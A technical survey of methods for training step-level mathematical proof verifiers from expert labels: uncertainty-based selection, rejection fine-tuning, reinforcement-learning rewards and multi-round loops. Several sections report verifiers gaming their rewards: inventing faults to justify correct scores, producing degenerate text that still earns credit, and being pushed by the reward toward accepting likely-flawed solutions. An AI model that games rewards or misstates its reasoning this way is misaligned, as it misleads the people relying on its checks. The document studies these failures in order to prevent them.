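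Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two for any model that judges outputs, using only its predictions and the labels already collected. The model predicts what share of experts would give each label. The method then treats that prediction as if it were worth a certain number of real labels, called the trust. A regression on the existing labels estimates the trust for each item from features such as how similar the item is to labelled ones. Real labels are added to the prediction, and the total evidence is the trust plus the number of labels. The uncertainty about the next label then splits exactly:

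$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *p* is the true, unknown distribution of labels among experts, *m* is the current best estimate of it, and *y* is the next label. The epistemic term is how much we expect to learn about *p* from one more label.

Suppose the verifier predicts that half the experts would accept each of two solutions, and the trust is five labels in both cases. One solution has no labels yet, and the other has ten, five on each side. The best estimate for both is 50%, which gives a total entropy of 1 bit. The formula splits this into 0.87 bits of aleatoric and 0.13 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the unlabelled solution, and 0.95 and 0.05 for the labelled one. One more label is therefore nearly three times as informative on the unlabelled solution, although ranking by total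 entropy would treat the two as equal.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, where the true odds are known. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, predicted the results of 100 rolls from a verbal description of each die. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. But total entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped only modestly.

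The same test gives a reason not to rely on a verifier's stated confidence. The model reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 on dice whose descriptions contained no information, but only 15 on dice whose descriptions let it predict the odds almost perfectly.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Lail gave the method between zero and ten of these judgments per pair and used each selection rule to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more.

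| Selection rule | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Total entropy | 8.2 |

Ranking cases by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by total entropy, which did no better than random choice. But simply labelling whatever had the fewest labels did about as well as the epistemic ranking. Trust was nearly the same for every pair, so the epistemic ranking was mostly a ranking by label count.

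This limits what the method can offer a project like OPV. Before selection, no solution in the pool has a label, so only differences in trust could separate one case from another, not label counts. Lail has shown that using differences in trust works on dice and in simulations, but not on real human labels. The method looks more useful once some solutions have had several readers. If three experts have disagreed about a solution, it helps to know whether a fourth reading of it would be more useful than a first reading of another solution.

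Ye and colleagues tried another way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They treated each written check as a separate hypothesis about the step, counting disagreement between checks as epistemic and uncertainty within a single check as aleatoric. The epistemic part predicted the model's mistakes almost as well as the total, and they concluded that most of the mistakes they could detect came from a lack of knowledge. Their way of dividing the uncertainty may explain part of this result. A model that has just written "this step is wrong because..." usually gives that verdict with high confidence, so little uncertainty remains within a check and nearly all of it counts as epistemic. An ambiguous labelling rule would also make the checks disagree, and this method would wrongly count that disagreement as epistemic.

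### Labels from the wrong part of the pool

Whether more labels reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which cases are labeled. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that labeling the wrong cases can leave it unchanged. In the paper's main example, a hidden coin flip determines the right answer to one kind of question. All the training data comes from another kind, whose labels are random and unrelated to the coin. A single label from the first kind would reveal the right answer, even though a million more from the second kind would not.

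Likewise, if a verifier's pool contains no proofs in topology, labelling more of the pool may not reduce the verifier's uncertainty about topology. Rare kinds of solution cause a milder form of this problem. Young shows that when only a small share of the data bears on a question, the number of random labels needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. Learning about a type of error found in one solution in a thousand will take on the order of a thousand random labels, which is a good reason to search for such cases instead of labelling at random.

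Young also examines the spread between separately trained models, which many teams use to measure epistemic uncertainty. In one setting, the models converge on the same prediction, so the spread falls to zero even though the real uncertainty has not changed. In another, the spread mostly reflects the models' random starting values. ActPRM's heads also start from random values, and a penalty holds them there, so some of their spread probably comes from the strength of that penalty. If a team changes the penalty or the number of heads, 0.005 may no longer be a good threshold.

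### The 80/20 split

Wu and colleagues fill 80% of each batch with the most uncertain cases. The other 20% is a random sample of high-consistency cases, on which the verifier's runs mostly agree. They include this sample to keep the verifier from becoming overconfident or forgetting what it already knows, and to let the experts correct confident errors, where the verifier is consistently wrong.

Because of the way the thresholds work, the random share is also the only way for a solution that the verifier usually accepts to reach an expert. Suppose a round has 5,000 labels, and the verifier accepts half of the solutions in the high-consistency pool. Then 4,000 labels go to solutions it mostly rejects, 500 to solutions it consistently rejects, and 500 to solutions it accepts. Only 10% of the budget therefore goes to the group that contains every flawed solution the verifier lets through.

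Some cases may belong to neither share, because Wu and colleagues don't say what score counts as high consistency. If the high-consistency pool starts at 0.8, for example, a solution on which the verifier's verdicts split evenly scores too high for the uncertain share and too low for the random one, so no expert reads it. A team can avoid this by drawing the random share from every case that the uncertainty rule did not select. Wu and colleagues also don't compare 80/20 with other ratios, so there is little reason to treat it as a recommended setting.

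### Variety within a batch

Each case gets its own uncertainty score, but experts label a whole batch before the team retrains the verifier. If the verifier's predictions are uncertain for one kind of argument, every solution that uses that argument gets a high score, and the batch fills up with near-duplicates. The first few labels may be enough to train the verifier on that kind of argument, making the rest redundant.

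Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, showed how badly this can go. They studied BALD, a score that measures how much a label is expected to reveal about a model's parameters $\omega$:

$$I(y;\omega) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(y\mid\omega)\right]$$

The BALD score is high when the model is unsure overall but plausible versions of it confidently disagree. People usually labeled the cases with the highest scores. Kirsch and colleagues tested this on a set of handwritten digits, making three slightly noisy versions of every image and choosing ten images at a time. BALD did worse than random choice because it kept selecting copies of the same image. Their alternative, BatchBALD, builds the batch one case at a time, using a joint score for the whole batch, $I(y_1,\ldots,y_b;\omega)$. A copy of a case already in the batch adds almost nothing to this score, so BatchBALD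 skips it. Even on the original images, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while BALD needed 250.

Simple entropy has the same weakness. *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) tested it on a set of photographs with varying numbers of copies and found that it selected copies of the same photograph together. A method that sorted the photographs into clusters and took one from each did much better, but it lost that advantage when it took several per cluster. The variety came from the clustering, and the choice of uncertainty measure mattered less.

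*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes two common ways to get a varied batch, which are clustering the cases and adding them one by one while comparing each candidate with those already chosen. BADGE, the method in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, 2019), combines uncertainty and variety in a single step. It estimates how each case would change the model in training and picks cases whose effects are large and different from one another.

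A third criterion is representativeness, or how typical a case is of the pool. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) lists it alongside uncertainty and variety. It guards against choosing odd cases. For example, a solution that the rewriting step has garbled may confuse the verifier and look unlike anything else in the pool. It would score high on both uncertainty and variety, but a label for it would be of little use.

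OPV's pool has 8 to 12 solutions to each problem, and several solutions to a hard problem are likely to be uncertain, so a batch of the most uncertain cases may repeat the same problems. If a team labels the 4,000 lowest-scoring cases and they include ten solutions to each problem, the batch covers only 400 problems. A limit of two solutions per problem would spread the same number of labels over 2,000 problems. Wu and colleagues don't describe any such limit. A limit would slow labeling, though, because an expert who has already worked through a problem and its reference solution can judge a second attempt faster than a solution to a new problem. Including two or three solutions per problem, chosen because the verifier places their errors at different steps or accepts one and rejects another, would keep most of the time savings and still give the verifier a varied batch.

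## Training on the labels: rejection fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

An expert's label is one number with a sentence or two of explanation. A verifier like OPV has to write a check of the whole solution, which can run to thousands of words, before giving the index of the first error. Experts don't write such checks, and paying them to do so would multiply the cost of each label.

Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both get round this by having models write the checks and using the expert's number to judge them.

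### Rejection fine-tuning

For each labelled solution, Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample several checks from the current verifier, and more from other reasoning models in the R1 and Qwen families.
2. Discard every check whose final index differs from the expert's.
3. Add the remaining checks to a growing collection and train the verifier to reproduce them.
4. Sample again from the improved verifier and repeat.

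By the end of the project, 40,000 expert labels had yielded over 80,000 usable checks. The filter compares only the indices and doesn't use the expert's explanation.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, show that this method can work with little data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K, the large set of human step labels. They kept a check only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and the text was not too long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, using about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning their largest model took 4.5 hours on a single GPU. On ProcessBench, their verifiers scored up to 8 points higher than classifiers trained on about 100 times as many labels.

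The strictness of the filter mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered checks by their overall verdict alone, they had about twice as much training data but got a substantially worse verifier. OPV's filter is stricter than that one but looser than their stricter one. On a flawed solution with seven steps, a check that rejects at a random step has a one in seven chance of matching the expert. On a valid solution the expert's label is always −1, so a check that skims the text and approves it always passes the filter.

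This filter can skew the training set toward acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of valid solutions and identifies the faulty step in flawed ones 20% of the time. With 16 checks on each of 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions, the filter keeps about 760 checks that accept and 160 that reject. Although the experts' labels were evenly balanced, 83% of the training examples now end in acceptance. Limiting the number of checks kept per solution and sampling more checks on the flawed ones would correct most of this imbalance.

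### Labels that yield no examples

If a check reaches the expert's index 5% of the time, the chance that all 16 checks miss it is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. When that happens, the team has paid for a label that gives it nothing to train on.

| Chance that one check matches the label | All 16 checks fail | All 64 checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
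| 1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

OPV's selection rule makes low match rates common. In the first stage, a solution counted as uncertain only if every index got less than a quarter of the votes, so the correct index must also have got less than a quarter. The match rate is even lower when the verifier is confidently wrong. If it accepts a flawed solution in nearly every run, almost none of its checks will match the label from an expert who found the mistake.

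This is a good reason to sample from other models too, as Wu and colleagues do. But imitating another model's text has risks. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers to judge whole proofs as correct or incorrect. The team tried fine-tuning on existing checks by several leading models, using only those where the models agreed. The verifier's reasoning got worse, probably because it copied the other models' mannerisms, and the team dropped the step.

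Another way to reach hard labels is to give the model a hint. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model often can't find an error by itself but can when it also sees a correct solution. They use two copies of the same model, a teacher that sees the reference solution and a student that doesn't. The student writes a check, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, this trains the student on text it wrote itself, so it gets corrections in the situations it actually runs into.

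They tested the result by letting a small model, Qwen3-8B, use the verifier's comments to revise its answers to hard mathematics problems for up to 20 rounds. It ended with 20.6% of its answers correct when the verifier was untrained and 27.4% when the verifier was hint-trained. Fine-tuning on teacher-written text gave no gain. The test measures how much the comments help a model revise its work, which is not quite the same as how often the verdicts are right. Still, OPV's experts already work from reference solutions, so a similar project could try hint training without extra labelling.

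### Whether fine-tuning is enough

Khalifa and colleagues used only rejection fine-tuning, to keep the method simple. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using labels that came from restarting a policy model at each step, not from experts. The model scored 36.2 on ProcessBench when trained with reinforcement learning and 23.1 when trained with rejection fine-tuning, slightly below the 24.1 of a plain classifier that wrote no checks. The training loss for rejection fine-tuning had stopped falling early on.

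The two results are probably compatible. Khalifa and colleagues started from models that already reasoned at length. Before fine-tuning, these models often ran on until they hit the length limit, or solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution. Fine-tuning removed much of this behaviour, and their smallest model gained over 70 points, far more than 1,000 examples could plausibly teach it about mathematics. Xiong and colleagues started from a model that hadn't been trained to reason at length, so it had to learn how to judge solutions. Rejection fine-tuning therefore seems better suited to teaching the form of a good check than to improving judgement. Even teaching the form may not require a separate stage, since Yang and colleagues found that a strong starting model picked up the task and the output format within the first few steps of reinforcement learning.

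Wu and colleagues use both methods but don't report what each one contributed. *AgentV-RL* (2026) applies them in the same order to a verifier that can call tools. Its fine-tuning stage leaves out the tools' replies, so the model learns to write only its own reasoning and tool calls.

### OPV's reward

In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes new checks throughout training, and every check gets a score. Let $\hat{\ell}$ be the verifier's index and $\ell^*$ the expert's. OPV's reward is

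$$R(\hat{\ell},\ell^*)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if exactly one of the two indices is } -1\\[2pt] \lambda^{|\hat{\ell}-\ell^*|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict scores −1. A right verdict scores 1 if the index is exact and less the further it is from the expert's step. Wu and colleagues don't state the λ they used. With λ = 0.5, the rewards for a seven-step solution are:

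| Verifier's index | Expert found no error | Expert found the first error at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.125 |

The reward includes partial credit because exact matches are rare on hard cases. If only exact matches earned credit, most checks of a subtle error would score zero, and the verifier would have little to learn from. Partial credit also suits the labels, since experts often disagree by a step or two.

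For OPV, the verifier wrote eight checks of each case, and the whole run lasted 80 steps. The rewards feed into DAPO, an algorithm that *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. DAPO takes over its central calculation from an earlier method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each check's reward is compared with the others for the same case:

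$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of check *i*, and *G* is the number of checks in the group. Training makes checks with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the expert's label is 3 and the eight checks return −1 (acceptance) four times, 4 twice, 3 once and 1 once. With λ = 0.5, the mean reward is −0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.80. The four acceptances each get an advantage of −0.97, the two checks that flagged step 4 each get 0.89, and the one that matched the expert's label gets 1.51. The check that flagged step 1 gets 0.58, so training will make it more likely even though step 1 is sound.

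### When rejecting is worth the risk

OPV's reward for a correct acceptance is always the full 1, but a correct rejection earns the full 1 only if it names the right step. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the consequence of this difference, but a short calculation shows it.

Let *q* be the chance that the solution is flawed, given everything the verifier can tell about it. Let *E* be the average location reward that the verifier would earn by rejecting a flawed solution. The expected rewards are then

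$$\text{accept: } (1-q)-q = 1-2q \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } -(1-q)+qE = q(1+E)-1$$

Rejecting has the higher expected reward only if

$$q>\frac{2}{3+E}$$

If the verifier always finds the exact step, *E* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the same as for a plain right-or-wrong reward. As *E* falls towards 0, the threshold rises towards 67%. A verifier that can't locate the error therefore does better by accepting some solutions that are probably flawed.

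If a seven-step solution is 55% likely to contain an error and all seven steps are equally suspect, the best guess is the middle step, which earns 0.39 on average when λ = 0.5. Rejecting then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of an error is above 59%. At 55%, accepting has an expected reward of −0.10 and rejecting −0.23, so the reward favours accepting a solution that is probably wrong. This bias is unfortunate because most open models already accept too much.

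A larger λ weakens the effect. At λ = 0.9, the same guess earns 0.84 and the threshold drops to 52%, but the verifier has a weaker incentive to find the exact step. A team could also raise the penalty for accepting a flawed solution. If that penalty is $1+c$ instead of 1, the threshold becomes $2/(3+c+E)$, and choosing $c = 1-E$ lowers it to 50%. With *E* at 0.39, the penalty would be about 1.6.

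The calculation assumes that training maximises the average reward. DAPO does so only approximately because it rescales rewards within each group, and the result also depends on the mix of valid and flawed cases. OPV did not end up lenient. Its published accuracy and F1 on OPV-Bench, if both cover the whole test set, imply that it accepted about 82% of valid solutions and rejected about 85% of invalid ones. The corresponding figures for its starting model are about 93% and 45%. The selection rule sent experts mostly solutions that the verifier had rejected. If many of those were flawed, the training data would have pushed the verifier towards strictness.

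Even a slight imbalance in the labels can matter more than the design of the reward. Xiong and colleagues used a plain right-or-wrong reward and normally trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps. When they didn't balance the data, 56.5% of the steps were good, and their larger model's ProcessBench score dropped from 60.5 to 47.9. The model had learned to approve almost any step, and training eventually became unstable.

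### Groups that give no signal

If every check in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so no check has an advantage and the case has no effect on training. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, this happens when the verdicts are all right or all wrong. The table gives the chance of this for a group of eight, and the average number of checks needed to get at least one right and one wrong verdict. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* derives that average as $1/(p(1-p))-1$, where *p* is the chance that one verdict is right.

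| Chance that one verdict is right | All eight are right or all are wrong | Average checks needed for both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 5 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 20 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 100 |

Xiong and colleagues ran into this problem with groups of four. Their judge's outputs became less varied until all four verdicts usually agreed, and progress stopped after about 200 training steps. They fixed it with a technique from *DAPO*. Most algorithms limit how far one update can raise or lower a word's probability, typically to 20% either way. Raising only the upper limit, to 28%, lets unlikely words become common more easily, which keeps the outputs varied.

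DAPO discards uniform groups and draws new cases until the batch is full. When the team added this step after its other improvements, its model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes hard cases likely to be discarded along with easy ones, so training concentrates on cases of medium difficulty. Discarding cases matters little for mathematics problems with known answers, which are plentiful, but for a verifier it wastes labels that an expert has already produced. It makes more sense to have the verifier write extra checks of the hard cases, as *Reinforce-Ada* does.

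*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies another drawback of discarding uniform groups. As the success rate falls towards zero, discarding them greatly magnifies the average push against wrong outputs but barely changes the push towards right ones, so the model mostly learns to avoid the mistakes it has made. This may matter less for a verifier's verdict than for a mathematical answer, because a verifier that stops accepting a flawed solution has to reject it. The verifier would still learn little about where the error is.

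OPV's graded reward lets the verifier learn from some groups of checks that would be useless under a right-or-wrong reward. If all eight checks reject a flawed solution but name different steps, their rewards usually differ, so the case is still useful for training. But if all eight accept the solution, every reward is −1 and the verifier learns nothing. Rejection fine-tuning also finds no examples in this kind of case. So even though experts can correct a confident error, neither method can easily train the verifier on the correction.

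One remedy is to compare each reward with a fixed number instead of the group's average, an option that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions. If that number is zero, eight wrong acceptances would all have negative advantages, and training would make acceptance less likely even though no check had found the error. The verifier may then learn to reject such solutions without learning why they are wrong.

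### Cases that OPV leaves out

Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues drop the highly ambiguous cases. They also drop trivial cases with obvious errors, so that the verifier doesn't rely on oversimplified patterns. Many of these would soon produce eight right verdicts and drop out anyway.

The ambiguous cases are more dangerous. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the total push on the verifier is largest when its verdicts split evenly, as they often do on borderline cases. If the label is wrong, that push goes in the wrong direction. Rejection fine-tuning has a similar weakness. If the experts mistakenly mark an error at step 3 of a valid solution, the filter discards every sound check and keeps only those that report an error there.

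Leaving out both extremes fits well with uncertainty sampling, because the cases on which the verifier's runs disagree are also the most likely to produce mixed rewards. Reinforcement learning can therefore use much of what the experts label.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward based on the expert's score doesn't measure whether the reasoning behind a verdict is sound. Shao and colleagues describe this problem for DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier summarises a proof's faults and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the reward depended on how close this score was to the expert's, so the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the faults.

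Their solution was to train a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's analyses:

1. Train a first verifier on the experts' scores alone.
2. Have experts read its analyses and rate each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults exist and justify the score.
3. Train the meta-verifier to predict these ratings.
4. Retrain the verifier with a reward that multiplies three factors: correct format, closeness to the expert's score, and the meta-verifier's rating.

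Because the factors are multiplied, a correct score with invented faults now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects them. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than better analyses. Expert ratings of a fresh sample would show how much the analyses improved.

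Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier has an easier task because AdvancedMathBench's experts annotate the whole proof. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each of the verifier's checks with the expert's notes and grades the match on a four-level scale, without any special training. Its grades agreed with experts' own assessments 96.7% of the time. The method works only on proofs that an expert has already annotated in detail, but that isn't a problem when training on expert labels.

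They also tested whether grading the reasons improves the verdicts. Starting from the same model, they trained one verifier with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. They then scored only the verdicts on 94 held-out proofs.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
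| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Grading the reasons raised the TNR by 4.8 points and the balanced F1 by 2.6. On a test of this size, 4.8 points is fewer than five proofs, so the difference could be due to chance. The larger change, between the first two rows, came from rewarding the verdict alone, which made the verifier much better at catching flawed proofs but noticeably worse at recognising valid ones.

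In Wu and Raghunathan's revision tests, rewarding verdicts alone helped only marginally, and adding a meta-verifier's grade for the comments had little effect. They did not have Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, which may judge comments poorly because it is a general model that saw neither expert notes nor examples of good and bad analyses. The combined evidence favours grading the reasons when detailed expert notes already exist, but it is too limited to justify paying for notes just for this purpose.

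When a solution is flawed, labels like OPV's partly test the verifier's reasons, because they include the index of the wrong step. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only checks that match this index exactly. Reinforcement learning is a looser test because it gives partial credit, as in the earlier example of the check that wrongly blamed step 1. When a solution is valid, the labels don't test the reasons at all, since a careless check that ends in −1 earns the same reward as a careful one.

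### Length bias and degenerate text

Yang and colleagues trained their verifiers with a reward based on whether the verdict was correct, and they describe two ways this can fail during a long training run.

The first concerns length. Each check consists of many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the algorithm has to decide how much weight each token gets. Under GRPO, every check has the same total weight, so each token in a short check counts for more. Under DAPO, every token has the same weight, so a long check counts for more in total. Suppose a group contains just two checks, a 500-token acceptance and a 4,500-token rejection:

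| Weighting | Total weight of the acceptance | Total weight of the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50% | 50% |
| DAPO | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced | 34% | 66% |

GRPO's equal totals look fair, but each token of the acceptance has nine times the weight of a token in the rejection. Early in training, verifiers accept too readily, and their acceptances are much shorter than rejections that have to explain an error. When a short acceptance happens to be right, GRPO reinforces it strongly, and the checks in Yang and colleagues' experiment shrank until they were almost empty. With DAPO's weighting the checks grew longer and more repetitive. The team's fix is a mixture:

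$$w_i=\eta\,\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}+(1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sum_{j}|o_j|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of each token in check *i*, $|o_i|$ is that check's length in tokens, and η = 0.6 gives the balanced row of the table. They chose 0.6 by trial, and it kept lengths stable for models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained OPV with DAPO and report no such drift, but their run lasted only 80 steps, compared with 300 or more in *ProofVerifier*.

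The second problem is degenerate text. A random verdict is right half the time, so a garbled check often earns a reward. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the verifier generates text that goes back and forth over whether to write "True" or "False", describes the proof as messy, and asserts that it contains several errors without properly demonstrating any. The verdict is correct, so the check earns the full reward. Rewarding a few such checks makes them more common. In the failed runs the team inspected, output quality usually collapsed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first visible signs.

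To stop this, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read every check for repetition, loops, irrelevant insertions and unsupported conclusions. A check with any of these faults earned no credit, whatever its verdict. This fluency judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of the checks in one stretch of training. The team reports true positive and true negative rates of about 96%, but these figures more likely mean that about 96% of the judge's flags and about 96% of its passes were right. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of normal checks would have flagged about 4% of all checks, which is more than this one did.

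With both fixes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. On 238 held-out proofs that humans had labelled, the largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. The fluency judge doesn't assess the mathematics, so a verifier still gets the full reward if it rejects a flawed proof by fluently describing an error that isn't there.

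## Running the loop over several rounds

After training, the new verifier checks the pool again and picks the next batch for the experts. Before each round, the team has to decide which version of the verifier picks the batch, whether to start training afresh, which old labels and solutions to keep, and whether another round is worth its cost. Judging by OPV's scores, progress can be very uneven from one round to the next.

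### OPV's results by stage

Wu and colleagues tested their starting model, two intermediate verifiers and the final one on OPV-Bench. The scores below are from tests without reference answers, using a majority vote over eight checks. Rough F1 counts any rejection of a flawed solution as correct, while exact-step F1 counts it only if the verifier names the same step as the experts. The last three columns are estimates based on the published accuracy and F1 and the test set's mix of valid and flawed solutions.

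| Verifier | Rough F1 | Exact-step F1 | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions rejected at the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.5 | 71.1 | 93% | 45% | 30% |
| After stage 1 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 91% | 48% | 30% |
| After stage 2 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 83% | 72% | 45% |
| Final OPV | 83.1 | 74.7 | 82% | 85% | 62% |

The first stage brought no gain, and rough F1 fell from 81.7 to 80.2 when the verifiers could also see a reference answer. Wu and colleagues offer no explanation, but their selection rule may be part of the reason. The starting model's main weakness was accepting more than half of the flawed solutions. The first-stage threshold of 0.25 picked only solutions that the verifier rejected in most of its runs, so few of the labels could correct that weakness.

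In the second stage, the verifier became much stricter. It caught 72% of flawed solutions, up from 48%, but wrongly rejected about twice as many valid ones. It also found the exact step containing the error in 45% of flawed solutions, up from 30%, but exact-step F1 stayed at 70.3 because the additional wrong rejections offset this gain. In the final stage, the verifier caught still more flawed solutions and wrongly rejected almost no additional valid ones.

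The cause of these gains is hard to identify because each later verifier had been through more rounds and had also learned from more labels. Reinforcement learning may be a third difference. Wu and colleagues describe both rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of every round, but their training details mention a "final on-policy RL stage". If reinforcement learning came only at the end, the last gain of 4.1 points reflects both reinforcement learning and the extra labels.

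Training the starting model on all the labels with rejection fine-tuning alone would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning without new labels. Isolating the effect of the rounds would cost more, because the team would have to pay experts to label the same number of cases, all chosen at once by the starting model. The team would then compare the resulting verifier with OPV.

### OPV and other models of 2025

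Wu and colleagues compared OPV with general models and one specialised process verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. All of them date from 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. These are the F1 scores without reference answers:

| Model | OPV-Bench, rough | OPV-Bench, exact step | ProcessBench, rough | ProcessBench, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 83.1 | 74.7 | 93.8 | 76.8 |
| OPV's starting model | 75.5 | 71.1 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
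| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 76.3 | 67.3 | 92.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 64.1 | 94.2 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 94.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 70.4 | 66.0 | 87.8 | 73.2 |

On OPV-Bench, OPV clearly outperforms models several times its size. On ProcessBench, it improves on its starting model but is 2.5 to 3.5 points behind three larger models at finding the exact step. When the models see reference answers, OPV also trails at finding the exact step but has the highest rough F1, at 94.4.

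OPV has an advantage on OPV-Bench because the test follows the same labelling rules as its training data and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the solutions in both. The other models had to infer from a prompt which small flaws to accept. OPV doesn't have that advantage on ProcessBench, but that test is also easier, and most of the models score near the top of the rough scale. Training probably made OPV much better at the kind of case its experts labelled and slightly better elsewhere.

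### Which checkpoint to use

Wu and colleagues use the best checkpoint so far, meaning the best saved copy of their verifier from training, to choose each new batch. To know which checkpoint is best, a team needs a labelled development set separate from its final test set, or it will gradually tune its choices to the test.

The most accurate checkpoint may not be the best one for choosing cases. Reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs less varied, as Xiong and colleagues found with their judge. If a verifier's runs agree on every case, whether or not they are right, its consistency score can't show which cases to select. One option is to use the most accurate checkpoint as the final verifier and measure uncertainty with an earlier one, saved before reinforcement learning.

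The next training run can start from the original model or continue from the latest verifier. Wu and colleagues describe both "updating" the current OPV and training a "new" one, so it is unclear which they did. Lightman and colleagues ran into instability when they retrained between rounds, and they could not diagnose it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a similar loop in which a reward model learns people's preferences and a policy model then trains on its scores. They simulated the human labels with a larger model, which let them run four rounds and repeat most experiments eight times. They trained the reward model from the same base in every round, so they did not test continuing from the previous round's reward model. They did test continuing from the previous round's policy model. Policies that restarted each round were the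 most reliable, while those that continued from the last checkpoint often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an early, weak reward model.

A verifier trained by reinforcement learning could get stuck in the same way, for example if an early round trained it to accept almost everything. Restarting avoids this. Its main drawback is the extra computing time, which is usually cheaper than expert time. Restarting also lets a team switch to a newer base model. Kong and colleagues, whose project followed OPV at the same laboratory, trained their verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Expert labels remain valid after such a switch, but some cases that were hard for the old model will be easy for the new one.

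### Old labels and new thresholds

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds: keeping them all, keeping only the latest, and drawing a sample from every round so that the total stayed constant. Keeping all the labels worked best. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. Combining the old reward models instead of the old data did worse than keeping all the labels when the models were small, but came close when they were larger.

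OPV also accumulates labels from round to round, along with the written checks used for rejection fine-tuning. The checks become outdated sooner than the labels, because an early verifier may have reached the right index through poor reasoning, and a later verifier can often write a better check for the same label. A team that restarts from the base model can therefore keep every label and replace the old checks.

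More labels can still make a verifier worse if they are mostly of one kind. Kong and colleagues added expert labels on difficult, error-prone proofs and measured the effect on 94 held-out proofs:

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra labels | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With the extra labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
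| Accepting only if all eight checks accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

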